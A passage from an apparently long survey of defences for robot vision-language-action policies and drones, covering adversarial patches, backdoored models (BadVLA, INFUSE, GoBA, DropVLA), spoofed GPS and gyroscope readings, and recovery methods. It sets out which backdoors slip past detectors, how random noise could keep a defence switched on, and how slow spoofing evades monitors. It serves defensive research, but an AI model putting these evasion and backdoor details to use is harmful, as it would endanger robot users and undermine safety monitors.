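The drop from 50% to 30% on Long is only four episodes out of 20, which could be chance. But the losses with the harmless patches, over 60 episodes each, were slightly larger, so the drop on Long is probably real. If these figures are right, the defence gains 38 points on attacked Long episodes and loses 20 on clean ones, so it would lower overall success on that suite unless more than about a third of episodes were under attack.

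An alarm might have prevented much of this loss. Wang, Li and Xu used images with harmless noise patches to set their threshold, so that the defence would rarely react to such patches, but they didn't report how often the robot completed its tasks with one in view.

The choice of region and treatment strongly affected success. When Zhu, Guo and colleagues covered every suspicious region with grey without first testing the effect, success under UADA was only 7.1%. When they repeated the whole search at every step without remembering earlier choices, success was 4.2%, and the repairs overlapped the patch much less. A repair that moves between steps may uncover the patch or hide something useful.

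Removing the discount for attention on the arm lowered success by only 2.5 points overall, though by 11.7 on Goal. The joint readings therefore seem to matter less here than in the work of Wang, Li and Xu, where they provide the alarm. Other parts of *RECLAIM* still used the arm's position in this test, so the 2.5-point drop probably understates the value of the joint readings.

The gain was also small on a second model, NORA, where the defence raised success under the UADA patch from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% on clean episodes. Zhu, Guo and colleagues report that the defence was also slow, averaging 0.55 seconds per control step, about twice the time of the undefended model. The full searches took most of the extra time. PAD averaged 2.4 seconds. Wang, Li and Xu call their defence lightweight but give no timings, and the 16 gradient calculations it runs after each alarm probably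 add computing time.

### TrustVLA: painting over a backdoor trigger

Image repair can also work when the fault is in the model, provided that the trigger is visible. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on two backdoors in *TrustVLA*. BadVLA trains a model to fail when a visual trigger appears, and INFUSE plants a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning on clean data. With either backdoor, the model's success rate was above 92% without the trigger and 0% with it.

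The defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like and has only a few clean episodes to learn from. The alarm relies on the model's internal activations, with no second sensor. For each image cell and layer, the defence passes the activations through the model's output layer and adds up the strength of the response across the vocabulary. From this total, S, it calculates an uncertainty:

U = V/(S + V)

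V is the vocabulary size. A stronger response means a larger S and a lower U. On clean images, uncertainty varies across the scene. With a trigger in view, it becomes low and nearly uniform in the later layers, perhaps because the backdoor adds the same signal to every cell. The alarm score combines this loss of variation with unusually strong responses and an unusual spread in the first layer, all measured against clean episodes.

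To find the trigger, the defence picks out cells that attract more attention in the later layers than in the model as a whole. It covers a group of up to 16 of the 256 cells and recalculates the alarm score. If this brings the score back to normal, the defence treats the group as the trigger and paints over it to match its surroundings. If no group brings the score back to normal, it treats the image as unsafe and stops.

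The table shows success without the defence, then with it, over 500 episodes per entry.

| Suite | BadVLA, trigger | BadVLA, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 0% → 97.6% | 97.8% → 98.2% | 0% → 97.4% | 97.6% → 97.4% |
| Object | 0% → 90.6% | 98.6% → 99.0% | 0% → 97.4% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| Goal | 0% → 88.6% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 95.8% → 95.0% |
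| Long | 0% → 84.0% | 94.0% → 92.8% | 0% → 86.6% | 92.6% → 92.4% |

The detector missed 11 of 4,000 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. Compressing every image, or adding noise to every image, left success in triggered episodes at 0%.

Most of the remaining loss came from failing to locate the trigger, not from failing to detect its presence. When Fu and colleagues gave the defence the exact location of the BadVLA trigger, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. In a separate test, choosing the region by attention alone gave 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full method. Attention also goes to objects the robot needs, and testing each region before painting over it helps to avoid erasing them. The repairs added at most about 50 milliseconds per query on average.

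On a physical arm running a backdoored π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger, the defence raised success from 1 to 15 out of 30 on one task and from 1 to 24 on another. Without the trigger, the same model succeeded 17 and 28 times. Fu and colleagues also trained two backdoors to imitate normal internal activity. The detector caught all 50 triggered episodes in each case, but they describe this as a small diagnostic and do not claim the defence is robust against an attacker who knows about it.

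A separate comparison suggests that the detector's performance depends heavily on the type of backdoor. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, adapted *TrustVLA*'s alarm and calibrated it on three tasks from Long. On the other seven tasks, the alarm detected every BadVLA episode and flagged only 0.6% of clean ones. Against GoBA, a backdoor that makes the robot fetch a particular box instead of the requested object, it detected 18% of triggered episodes and flagged 51% of clean ones. Against DropVLA, which makes the gripper open at the wrong moment, it detected 0.4% of triggered episodes.

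Unfamiliar tasks may explain part of this, or the adaptation may, since the comparison comes from a competitor. But even with clean episodes from all the tasks available, the alarm caught only 19% of GoBA episodes and 10% of DropVLA ones. GoBA produces a smooth, purposeful movement towards the wrong object, and its triggered episodes had an AUC of 0.27, meaning the detector usually scored them as more normal than clean ones.

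The GoBA box is small and the task doesn't require it, so painting over it might well have restored the correct behaviour, but the defence only attempts this repair after an alarm. False alarms could also do harm, because the defence halts if it finds no region that brings the score back to normal when masked. With half of all clean episodes flagged, this could stop the robot from completing many tasks it would otherwise have finished.

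## Changing the policy's computation when an alarm fires

A defence can change the policy's internal calculations while a patch is in view, instead of masking the patch in the input image. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues do this by weakening one internal feature that becomes active when a patch appears. They tested this response with a real detector, a perfect detector and no detector, which separates the value of detection from the value of the response.

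### Finding the feature and subtracting it

Each layer of a VLA model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model mixes many pieces of information in each one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes the same activations as the sum of a few features. In the standard form that *Llama Scope* (2024) sets out, an encoder works out how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

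z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each feature, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the activations. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most strengths at zero. For π0.5, Horiba and colleagues used a variant that keeps only the 12 strongest features.

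To find the right feature, they switched a patch on and off at random in ten trial episodes and chose the feature whose strength followed the patch most consistently. They had trained the autoencoder only on clean episodes, so the feature probably also has some role in the policy's normal operation.

The detector is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability that a patch is present:

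p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

h̄ is the average of the activations over all positions in the input, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w and b come from training on frames with and without a patch. The alarm goes off when p exceeds a threshold, which Horiba and colleagues chose so that it would flag at most 2% of clean frames. The defence then changes the activations at a layer no earlier than the one the probe reads:

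**h̃ = h − g × λ × z × d**

The gate g is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, z is the current strength of the chosen feature, d is its direction, and λ is the fraction of the feature to remove. If z is 5 and λ is 0.2, the defence subtracts one unit of d and leaves four. At λ = 1 it would remove the whole feature. The subtraction affects the action chosen from the same image that caused the alarm, because the probe's output is ready before the calculation reaches the altered layer.

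However, the subtraction is crude because it applies equally to every position in the input, including the words of the instruction and parts of the image far from the patch.

### The same response with four kinds of gate

The attack was a UADA patch on LIBERO-Long, visible during three or ten intervals of ten frames each. Horiba and colleagues had retrained π0.5 to work from one camera instead of two, which probably explains why it completed only 54.4% of clean episodes. Each entry in the table covers 500 episodes. A perfect detector never raises an alarm on a clean episode, so its result on clean episodes is the same as with no defence.

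| Model and condition | No defence | Gated by the probe | Always on | Gated by perfect detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5, ten appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| π0.5, three appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% | 52.2% |
| π0.5, no attack | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% | 54.4% |
| SmolVLA, ten appearances | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA, three appearances | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |
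| SmolVLA, no attack | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% | 41.4% |

With ten patch appearances, adding the probe doubled π0.5's success compared with constant suppression, from 16.2% to 32.4%. This is because suppression lowers success when there is no patch, by 19 points for π0.5 in clean runs, and most frames have no patch even under attack. Without the probe, this defence would therefore do more harm than good.

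Improving the detector further would achieve little, because the response to an alarm limits this defence. The probe missed about 15% of the frames with a patch, yet suppression recovered 6.4 points with the probe and 3.2 with perfect detection. A response that fully restored the policy's normal behaviour would have recovered all 28.4 points that π0.5 lost to the ten appearances.

Constant suppression did more damage with three appearances than with ten, probably because Horiba and colleagues set the suppression strength λ to 0.3 for three appearances and 0.2 for ten. They tuned λ for each attack frequency on separate trial episodes. A real defender wouldn't know the frequency in advance, though the best values were close enough that one compromise setting might work.

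### Which gains are larger than chance

With 500 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500]

For 26.0% and 32.4% this is 2.9 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far on each side. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

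| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| π0.5, ten appearances: probe against no defence | +6.4 | +0.8 to +12.0 |
| π0.5, three appearances: probe against no defence | +2.4 | −3.8 to +8.6 |
| SmolVLA, ten appearances: probe against no defence | +1.4 | −1.7 to +4.5 |
| SmolVLA, three appearances: probe against no defence | +1.0 | −3.9 to +5.9 |
| π0.5, ten appearances: perfect detection against no defence | +3.2 | −2.3 to +8.7 |
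| π0.5, ten appearances: perfect detection against probe | −3.2 | −8.9 to +2.5 |
| π0.5, ten appearances: always on against no defence | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.8 |
| π0.5, no attack: always on against no defence | −19.2 | −25.2 to −13.2 |
| SmolVLA, no attack: probe against no defence | −4.8 | −10.8 to +1.2 |

The harm from constant suppression is well established. The benefit of gated suppression is much less certain, since only one of the four gains under attack is distinguishable from zero, and with four chances to find one, a result this close to the edge is weak evidence. All four do point the same way, and their average of 2.8 points has an interval of about 0.3 to 5.3. The defence probably helps against this attack, but not by much. (These intervals treat the runs as independent. If the versions shared their starting states, a paired analysis might narrow them.)

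SmolVLA's 4.8-point loss on clean episodes could also be chance. If it is real, the defence lowers that model's overall success unless more than about 77% of episodes are under attack, because the gain under attack is only 1.4 points.

### Other patches, and a patch that stays in view

The effect was much larger for a different patch, a plain picture of a robot gripper that Horiba and colleagues had not optimised. It did more harm than UADA, cutting π0.5's success to 4.4% with ten appearances. A probe trained on this patch, with the same kind of suppression, raised success to 33.6%, a gain too large to be explained by chance. But under constant suppression, the robot completed no episodes. One possible reason is that the feature that responds to a picture of a gripper also helps the policy track its real one, but the experiment doesn't test this.

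The gripper probe flagged 9.45% of frames without a patch, compared with 1.47% for the UADA probe in the same kind of test. Horiba and colleagues don't report the clean success rate with the gripper probe. Suppression is very harmful when it runs all the time, so false alarms on nearly one frame in ten might also do significant harm.

When the UADA patch stayed in view for the whole episode, suppression lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4% without a defence to 9.0% with the probe and 7.4% with perfect detection. Every alarm from the perfect detector was correct, so in the identity for defended success r was 7.4% and c was 12.4%, and responding lost 5 points. The probe may have done slightly less harm because it sometimes failed to raise the alarm. Suppression seems to help the robot through a short disturbance, after which the unaltered policy takes over. The suppressed policy can't reliably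 complete a whole task, since it completes only about a third of tasks even on clean images.

It is also unclear how much the choice of feature matters. Horiba and colleagues used the same detector to suppress features picked at random from the deeper layers. Some of these also raised success, though by less than the chosen feature did, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the policy's reaction to the image in general.

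The UADA probe flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, although it mostly ignored plain white and black patches. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could therefore keep the suppression switched on by putting a sheet of random noise in view of the camera. Judging by the clean results, π0.5 might then lose up to 19 points. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work.

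### Suppressing dangerous concepts

*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gated suppression against dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of petrol on a lit stove. It finds a direction in the activations for each concept on a list, such as "gasoline" or "knife", and weights each concept by how dangerous it is. When the weighted total exceeds a threshold, the defence reduces the eight riskiest concepts by 60% and lets the robot continue.

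With π0.5, the attack success rate on dangerous LIBERO tasks fell from 86.3% to 9.1%, while clean success fell only from 79.4% to 76.9%. This is more evidence that a gate can keep the loss of clean success small. These tasks can't be used to test whether suppression raises task success under attack, because carrying out the instruction is the harm.

### Choosing among several actions

A policy that picks its actions partly at random can propose several and let a separate program choose among them. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of the VLA model π0 that writes a plan before it acts. At each step of the plan, the policy proposes ten action sequences. Ten copies of the simulator play them out, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, compares images of each predicted outcome with the plan. The robot uses the first sequence whose predicted outcome matches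 the plan.

The monitor for DeepThinkVLA also compared the plan with the actions, but when they disagreed it could only stop the robot. Here a disagreement leads to a different action, so the robot can still complete the task after a sequence is rejected.

The table shows the results for the policy with the most training data, with 50 attempts at each task.

| Condition | One sequence | Best of ten |
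|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

All six gains are well outside the margin of error. But Wu, Li and colleagues tested unfamiliar conditions without an attacker, so the table doesn't show that choosing among actions raises success under attack.

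The checking runs at every step of the plan, without an alarm. It raised success on familiar tasks too, so, unlike with feature suppression, there was no harm for a detector to limit. An alarm might still save time, because each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, even though the system runs the queries in the background.

The simulator also gave the method an advantage that a physical robot wouldn't have. After choosing a sequence, Wu, Li and colleagues set every copy of the simulator to the state that sequence had reached, so the prediction was always exact. In effect, the robot had up to ten tries at each step and kept one that worked. They suggest that a physical robot could use a learned world model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings, but either would make errors.

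### When every candidate is bad

Choosing among candidates can't help if none of them would work. With a new background and camera angle, the policy succeeded 25% of the time by itself. If ten full attempts failed independently, at least one would succeed in 94% of cases (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With choosing, the policy succeeded only 45% of the time, so either the candidates tended to fail together or the checker often chose badly. Wu, Li and colleagues name both as limits of the method. For policies trained on less data, choosing made little difference on new combinations of skills. Success went from 18% to 16% with the smallest training set and from 23% to 26% with the middle one.

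An adversarial patch would probably make the candidates fail together, because they all start from the same attacked image. OpenVLA completed no tasks under UADA, so ten samples from it under that attack may not include a usable one.

Errors in the checker are a separate problem. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured their effect with π0.5 on tasks that had safety limits, again without an attacker. A simulator predicted the next five control steps of each candidate and scored them for progress and safety. The robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely with one candidate. With 75 candidates, it completed 49.8% safely when the simulator's predictions were exact, and 47.0% on average when the researchers added errors to them.

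More candidates can make the result worse, because the highest-scoring action among 75 is more likely to be one the checker has overrated than the highest-scoring among five. In one group of tasks near a simulated human hand, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Choosing at random among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, partly fixed this. For one type of error, it raised safe completion across all tasks from 48.7% to 53.0%.

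These errors were accidental, but an attacker could cause them on purpose if the checker uses the same camera as the policy. *VeriSpace* (2026) trains a separate network to score candidate actions by their geometry and their progress towards the goal. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses no outside checker and ranks candidates by a measure of the policy's own confidence. A patch disturbs the calculation that produces this confidence, so confidence may be a poor guide to which action is safe under attack.

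## Drones and rovers that replace a spoofed sensor

Image repair and feature suppression both leave a VLA model dependent on the camera under attack. On a drone or a wheeled rover, a computer can instead predict much of the vehicle's motion from physics and use the prediction in place of a false sensor reading. Researchers built such defences years before the experiments on VLA models, to keep the vehicle moving after an alarm.

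An attacker can broadcast fake satellite signals to shift a drone's GPS position, or use sound to disturb its gyroscopes, which measure how fast it is turning. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) mentions GPS spoofing that interfered with the missions of US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. The vehicle's controller then causes the damage by responding to the false readings. If the GPS places a drone 20 metres to the left of its true position, the controller steers it to the right to compensate.

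### Predicting a reading and replacing it

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, use a model of the vehicle to predict what each sensor should read:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t

y_t = C x_t + D u_t

Here x is the vehicle's state (its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation), u is the autopilot's target state, and y is the predicted result. Choi and colleagues fit the matrices A, B, C and D to records of normal trips. A further step converts y into sensor readings, for instance altitude into air pressure.

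The monitor then adds up the gaps between the measured readings m and the predicted readings m̂:

**r = Σ |m_t − m̂_t|**

On the 3DR Solo, a commercial quadcopter, the sum covers 575 milliseconds, or 230 passes through the control loop. The alarm threshold is the largest total from normal flights plus a margin. Suppose the threshold is 10. An attack that opens a gap of 0.5 on every pass sets off the alarm after 20 passes, or 50 milliseconds. A gap of 0.04 on every pass adds up to only 9.2 by the end of the window, so it causes no alarm.

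If a window ends without an alarm, the monitor resets its prediction to the measured reading and the sum to zero. Without these resets, the model's small errors would build up and cause false alarms. The monitor also uses the average error in one window to correct for wind in the next.

After an alarm, the controller receives the predicted reading instead of the suspect one, and the other sensors stay in use. The monitor keeps comparing the two readings and switches back to the sensor once the gap has stayed small for long enough. The method still works if an attacker disturbs two of three identical gyroscopes, whereas a majority vote among the three would fail.

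### Ten seconds of flight

Choi and colleagues tested the defence on four simulated vehicles, a physical quadcopter and a physical rover, using software to falsify the sensor readings. With all three gyroscopes under attack, the undefended quadcopter turned over and crashed, while the defended one kept hovering. With a 20-metre GPS error, the undefended quadcopter left its square route, while the defended one deviated only slightly from the route. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate with or without the defence.

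Recovery meant staying close to the expected state for a set time, for example within 3 metres for 10 seconds, rather than completing the mission. The substitute readings lasted at least 10 seconds in light or moderate wind. With every gyroscope under attack, they lasted only about 3 seconds, even though the defence also used the accelerometers and magnetometers in that case.

At the chosen settings, the monitor raised no false alarms in 20 simulated missions and missed no attacks in another 20. With so few missions, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14% per mission. In wind above about 27 miles per hour, the gap could exceed the threshold without any attack, causing a false alarm. Strong wind also made the substitute readings used after an alarm less accurate.

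### How drift limits the time

A vehicle without GPS can estimate its position by adding up its accelerations to get its speed, then adding up its speeds to get the distance travelled. A constant error b in the estimated acceleration produces a speed error of b × t after t seconds and a position error of:

**e = ½ b t²**

If the vehicle can tolerate a position error of e, it can therefore fly without GPS for √(2e/b) seconds.

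| Constant acceleration error | Time until 3 metres off | Time until 10 metres off |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01 m/s² | 24 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 0.05 m/s² | 11 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.5 m/s² | 3.5 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

A model with a hundredth of the acceleration error keeps the position error within a given limit for only ten times as long. Keeping it within 3 metres for 10 seconds requires a constant acceleration error of no more than 0.06 m/s².

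Losing the gyroscopes is worse because the position error then grows with the cube of time. If the estimated rotation rate is off by a constant amount, the error in the drone's tilt grows steadily. A tilted drone accelerates sideways, so the acceleration error grows too. At an error of one degree per second, the drone is 3 metres off course in less than 5 seconds.

A working speed sensor considerably extends the time before the position estimate drifts too far, because the vehicle then has to integrate only once, from speed to position. A constant speed error of 0.1 m/s takes 100 seconds to produce 10 metres of drift. A defence should therefore keep using every sensor that the attacker hasn't reached.

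### Isolating only the sensors under attack

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a system that diagnoses which sensors are compromised before responding to an alarm. After an existing detector raises the alarm, DeLorean checks how abruptly each part of the vehicle's estimated state, such as its position or tilt, is changing. If a change exceeds the normal limit in two successive comparisons, DeLorean treats the corresponding sensor as compromised. The limit is the median change in attack-free trips plus three standard deviations.

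DeLorean disconnects the spoofed sensors and estimates the missing values by running a model of the vehicle forward from its last trusted state. It combines these estimates with live readings from the remaining sensors, and a recovery controller uses the result to steer.

The tests covered three physical drones, a physical rover and two simulated vehicles. Dash and colleagues added errors to up to five types of sensor at once, including GPS errors of 5 to 50 metres. A mission counted as a success if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. The table gives mission success on the simulated vehicles for DeLorean and three earlier methods. PID-Piper uses a learned model to produce control commands that depend less on false readings. LQR-O disconnects every sensor after any alarm.

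| Sensor types attacked | Choi and colleagues' method | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

The low figures for Choi and colleagues' method are consistent with their own tests, because a vehicle that stays stable for 10 seconds may still never reach its destination. In this comparison, vehicles using the method also crashed in every mission where three or more sensor types were attacked.

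Diagnosis improved flight quality as well as the outcome. With one sensor type under attack, LQR-O lengthened missions by 14.5%, compared with 2.4% for DeLorean. In one flight, LQR-O sent a drone to 18 metres instead of 10 because it had disconnected the sensors that could have measured the climb. With all five types under attack, DeLorean had no reliable sensors to keep using, and the two methods performed identically.

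The success rate was 82% with every sensor type compromised, despite drift, probably because the attacks ended before the missions did. Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker's equipment had a range of at most 200 metres, which a drone flying at 10 m/s crosses in 20 seconds. Once the GPS is reliable again, the drone can correct its course before it arrives.

The physical vehicles running DeLorean completed every mission with up to three sensor types under attack, and 80% of missions with five under attack. None crashed, and the failed missions ended an average of 15.6 metres from the target.

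### False alarms and the missing baseline

A false alarm in this kind of defence delays the mission but usually doesn't make it fail. Dash and colleagues simulated 20 attack-free missions per method in a 15 km/h wind. Three simpler ways of identifying compromised sensors triggered unnecessary recoveries in 15% to 20% of missions and delayed them by more than 10% on average. DeLorean's second check reduced the rate to 5%, or one mission in 20, with an average delay of about 1%. That mission would have failed if the drone had responded to the false alarm by landing.

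The gain in success under attack is harder to calculate, because Dash and colleagues compared recovery methods with one another and did not report success without recovery. In the identity for defended success, r is known but c is not. For a gyroscope attack, c is probably close to zero, since the drone soon crashes. For a GPS attack that ends halfway, an undefended drone might return to its route and still arrive, so the gain could be well below the 100% in the table.

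*Chameleon* (2026) uses a learned model of the vehicle to replace corrupted data. In its unprotected baseline, all five missions failed, with an average deviation of 271 metres. However, the attacker corrupted the autopilot's memory, which may do more damage than a false sensor signal.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Researchers generally simulate physical attacks by adding errors in software, and there is no standard way of doing so (Dash and Pattabiraman, 2025).

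### Errors small enough to pass as noise

GPS is ordinarily off by about 5 metres, so an attacker can pass off a small shift as normal error. Choi and colleagues tested this on their rover by shifting its GPS longitude by about 0.00001 degrees, roughly a metre at the equator. While the rover drove straight, the attack stayed below the monitor's threshold and slowly pushed the rover to one side. The monitor detected the attack only when the rover made a sharp turn that the attacker hadn't anticipated. The substitute readings stopped further drift but couldn't undo the existing deviation, because by then the model's starting position was wrong.

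On a long straight route, such an attack might never trigger an alarm. Resetting the prediction to the measured reading every half second makes the attack harder to detect, because a false position that changes slowly enough becomes part of the prediction. Choi and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could make secret, unpredictable manoeuvres to expose the attacker.

DeLorean deals with slow attacks by keeping older records. Its detector took under 3.3 seconds to notice a small constant error in all the sensors, but 15 to 18 seconds when only the GPS was affected. DeLorean therefore records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current window and starts from the state recorded at the end of the previous one.

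This protects the starting point but leaves less time before drift becomes too large. If the last trusted state is 15 seconds old and the model's acceleration error is 0.05 m/s², the estimated position is already 5.6 metres off when recovery begins, more than half of the 10-metre error allowed for a successful mission.

Dash and colleagues also tried to contaminate the records with three attacks on a simulated drone, using random, growing or intermittent errors. Two of the attacks got false values into the records, after pushing the drone 2.1 and 3.3 metres off its path. The drone still recovered because the contamination was small. An attacker who stays hidden this way can do limited harm in open air, but a 3-metre deviation could matter next to a building.

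### Newer ways to recover

In *SpecGuard*, the same research group (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) changed the controller that takes over after the alarm. They used reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy to respect flight rules such as a minimum altitude or a no-fly boundary. An earlier method had prevented a crash by letting a drone sink to 15 metres, below its 25-metre minimum.

*SpecGuard* recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of attacks on a single sensor and broke no flight rules in 87.5%. Its recovery rate was about twice that of earlier methods, including DeLorean. DeLorean had recovered from every single-sensor attack in its own tests, so these percentages depend on the missions and on the definition of success.

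*SpecGuard* also provides a rare comparison between two versions of a defence policy, one that controls the vehicle throughout and one that takes over only after an alarm. The alarm-triggered version needed a quarter of the training time and returned the vehicle to a safe state three times as fast. This may be because a policy that only handles recovery has less to learn. *ARMOR*, part of the thesis *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles* (2025), continues research on the always-on approach by training control policies to withstand attacks.

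A trusted outside position can remove the time limit. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates attacks that slowly shift the satellite-derived positions of a group of drones by up to 1 centimetre per second. Some drones have a trusted position reference, and the others calculate their positions from their distances to those drones. In 400-second flights, the average position error was 0.45 metres for drones with their own reference and 0.56 metres for the rest, however fast the false signal drifted. A model with a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would be 4 kilometres off after 400 seconds.

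Even this substitute is less accurate than the spoofed GPS reading until the attack has shifted the reported position by about half a metre. Switching immediately would therefore make the position estimate slightly worse, but waiting is risky if the attack speeds up.

The reference must also be one the attacker can't corrupt. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that if too many sensors are compromised, several different vehicle states may fit the readings equally well. The readings then can't identify the real state, and a better controller helps only if its actions are safe for all the states that fit.

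These methods don't transfer easily to a robot arm, because its joint readings can't replace the camera. In their 2025 tutorial on recovery, Dash and Pattabiraman list cameras and laser scanners as future work.

### Landing instead of continuing

As a simpler fallback, many drones can land when something goes wrong. Like a halt, a safe landing doesn't count towards defended success, but it can be better than continuing and risking a crash. With two sensor types under attack, PID-Piper completed 20% of missions and crashed in 64%, so a reliable landing would have prevented many more crashes than the number of successful missions it gave up.

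However, *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover* (Dash and Pattabiraman, 2025) warns that the drone may land somewhere dangerous. It may also fall into the attacker's hands, in which case forcing a landing could be the purpose of the attack.

A drone also needs sensors for a controlled landing. It can't descend steadily without knowing its tilt, and Choi and colleagues note that a fail-safe mode without enough reliable sensors can end in an immediate crash. Substitute readings are therefore useful even when the drone can't complete its mission. Choi and colleagues intended their 10 seconds for an emergency landing or a human takeover, which takes about 3 to 7 seconds in highly automated cars. To land from 30 metres within 10 seconds, a drone would have to descend at 3 m/s.

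The best response may change during an attack. With an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² and a 10-metre limit on position error, a drone flying at 10 m/s can just cross a 200-metre attack zone. At 5 m/s the crossing takes 40 seconds and the position estimate would be 40 metres off by the end, so the slower drone should use the first few seconds to turn back or land.

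## Retraining the policy on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model further on attacked images, so the defence is in place before the first attacked image arrives. How much it helps depends largely on whether the attack resembles those used in training.

### Teaching the visual encoder to ignore a patch

Xu and colleagues designed a defence alongside their EDPA patch. Both the attack and the defence work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that the visual encoder produces for each cell of the image.

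Let p_i be the embedding of cell i in the clean image, p′_i its embedding with the patch in view, and w_j the embedding of word j in the instruction. The attack adjusts the patch to increase two quantities. The first is large when a cell no longer resembles its own clean version more than it resembles other cells:

−(1/N) Σ_i log [exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(p_i, p′_k)/τ)]

Here N is the number of cells, cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. The second quantity is the average change in how well each cell matches each word:

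(1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j |cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j)|

M is the number of words. The first quantity gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%. When the finished patch is in view, the model's attention moves from the arm and objects to the patch.

The defence trains the encoder to undo this change. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the one in training, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, training minimises:

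**½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²**

The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values, and the second pulls the patched image's embeddings towards the clean ones. Training changes only the visual encoder, so the frozen language model and action decoder receive embeddings they can already use. Neither term depends on actions, so this training requires images from the robot's tasks but no record of the correct movements.

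Training uses every intermediate version of the patch, and the patch restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, because the encoder might otherwise learn to ignore only one particular patch. However, a training patch sometimes covers the object the robot needs. The second term then trains the encoder to describe an object that isn't visible, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge could do harm.

They tested OpenVLA on 50 attempts at each LIBERO task, with three random seeds. The table gives failure rates before and after retraining.

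| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No patch | 14.1% → 17.9% | 12.0% → 17.3% | 26.9% → 22.8% | 48.1% → 49.0% |
| Random patch | 34.8% → 19.4% | 39.2% → 16.0% | 37.9% → 23.0% | 74.9% → 50.2% |
| UADA | 98.9% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.6% | 99.6% → 97.4% |
| UPA | 99.1% → 46.6% | 92.1% → 43.9% | 98.9% → 68.3% | 99.6% → 86.7% |
| EDPA | 100% → 39.4% | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 73.9% | 100% → 91.2% |

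Retraining raised average success under EDPA from zero to 34%. It also protected against UPA and, less well, UADA, although the training used only EDPA patches. Random patches became almost harmless. But on Long, the retrained model still failed more than 86% of the time under every optimised attack.

Xu and colleagues report that clean failures rose by 1.6 points, while the rates in the table give an average rise of 1.5. That average includes an unexplained 4.1-point drop in clean failures on Goal. On the other three suites, clean failures rose by 3.3 points on average.

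Xu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker with access to the new encoder could probably do more damage than the table shows.

### Acting correctly from the first attacked image

Retraining works without an alarm, so it avoids the detection delay that lowers success when an image is repaired late. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) attributes failures under disturbance, especially in long tasks, to early action errors that accumulate. A retrained encoder can prevent the first of those errors.

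However, the correction is imperfect, and it has to work on every attacked image. A small error that remains after retraining can recur at each step and accumulate in the same way. This may be why Xu and colleagues' defence did so little on Long. An immediate but partial repair can therefore fail on a long task, as can a complete repair that comes late.

As with a monitor, the gain under attack has to outweigh the loss on clean episodes. If retraining gains G points on the first and loses L on the second, it breaks even when the share of episodes under attack is:

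**q = L/(L + G)**

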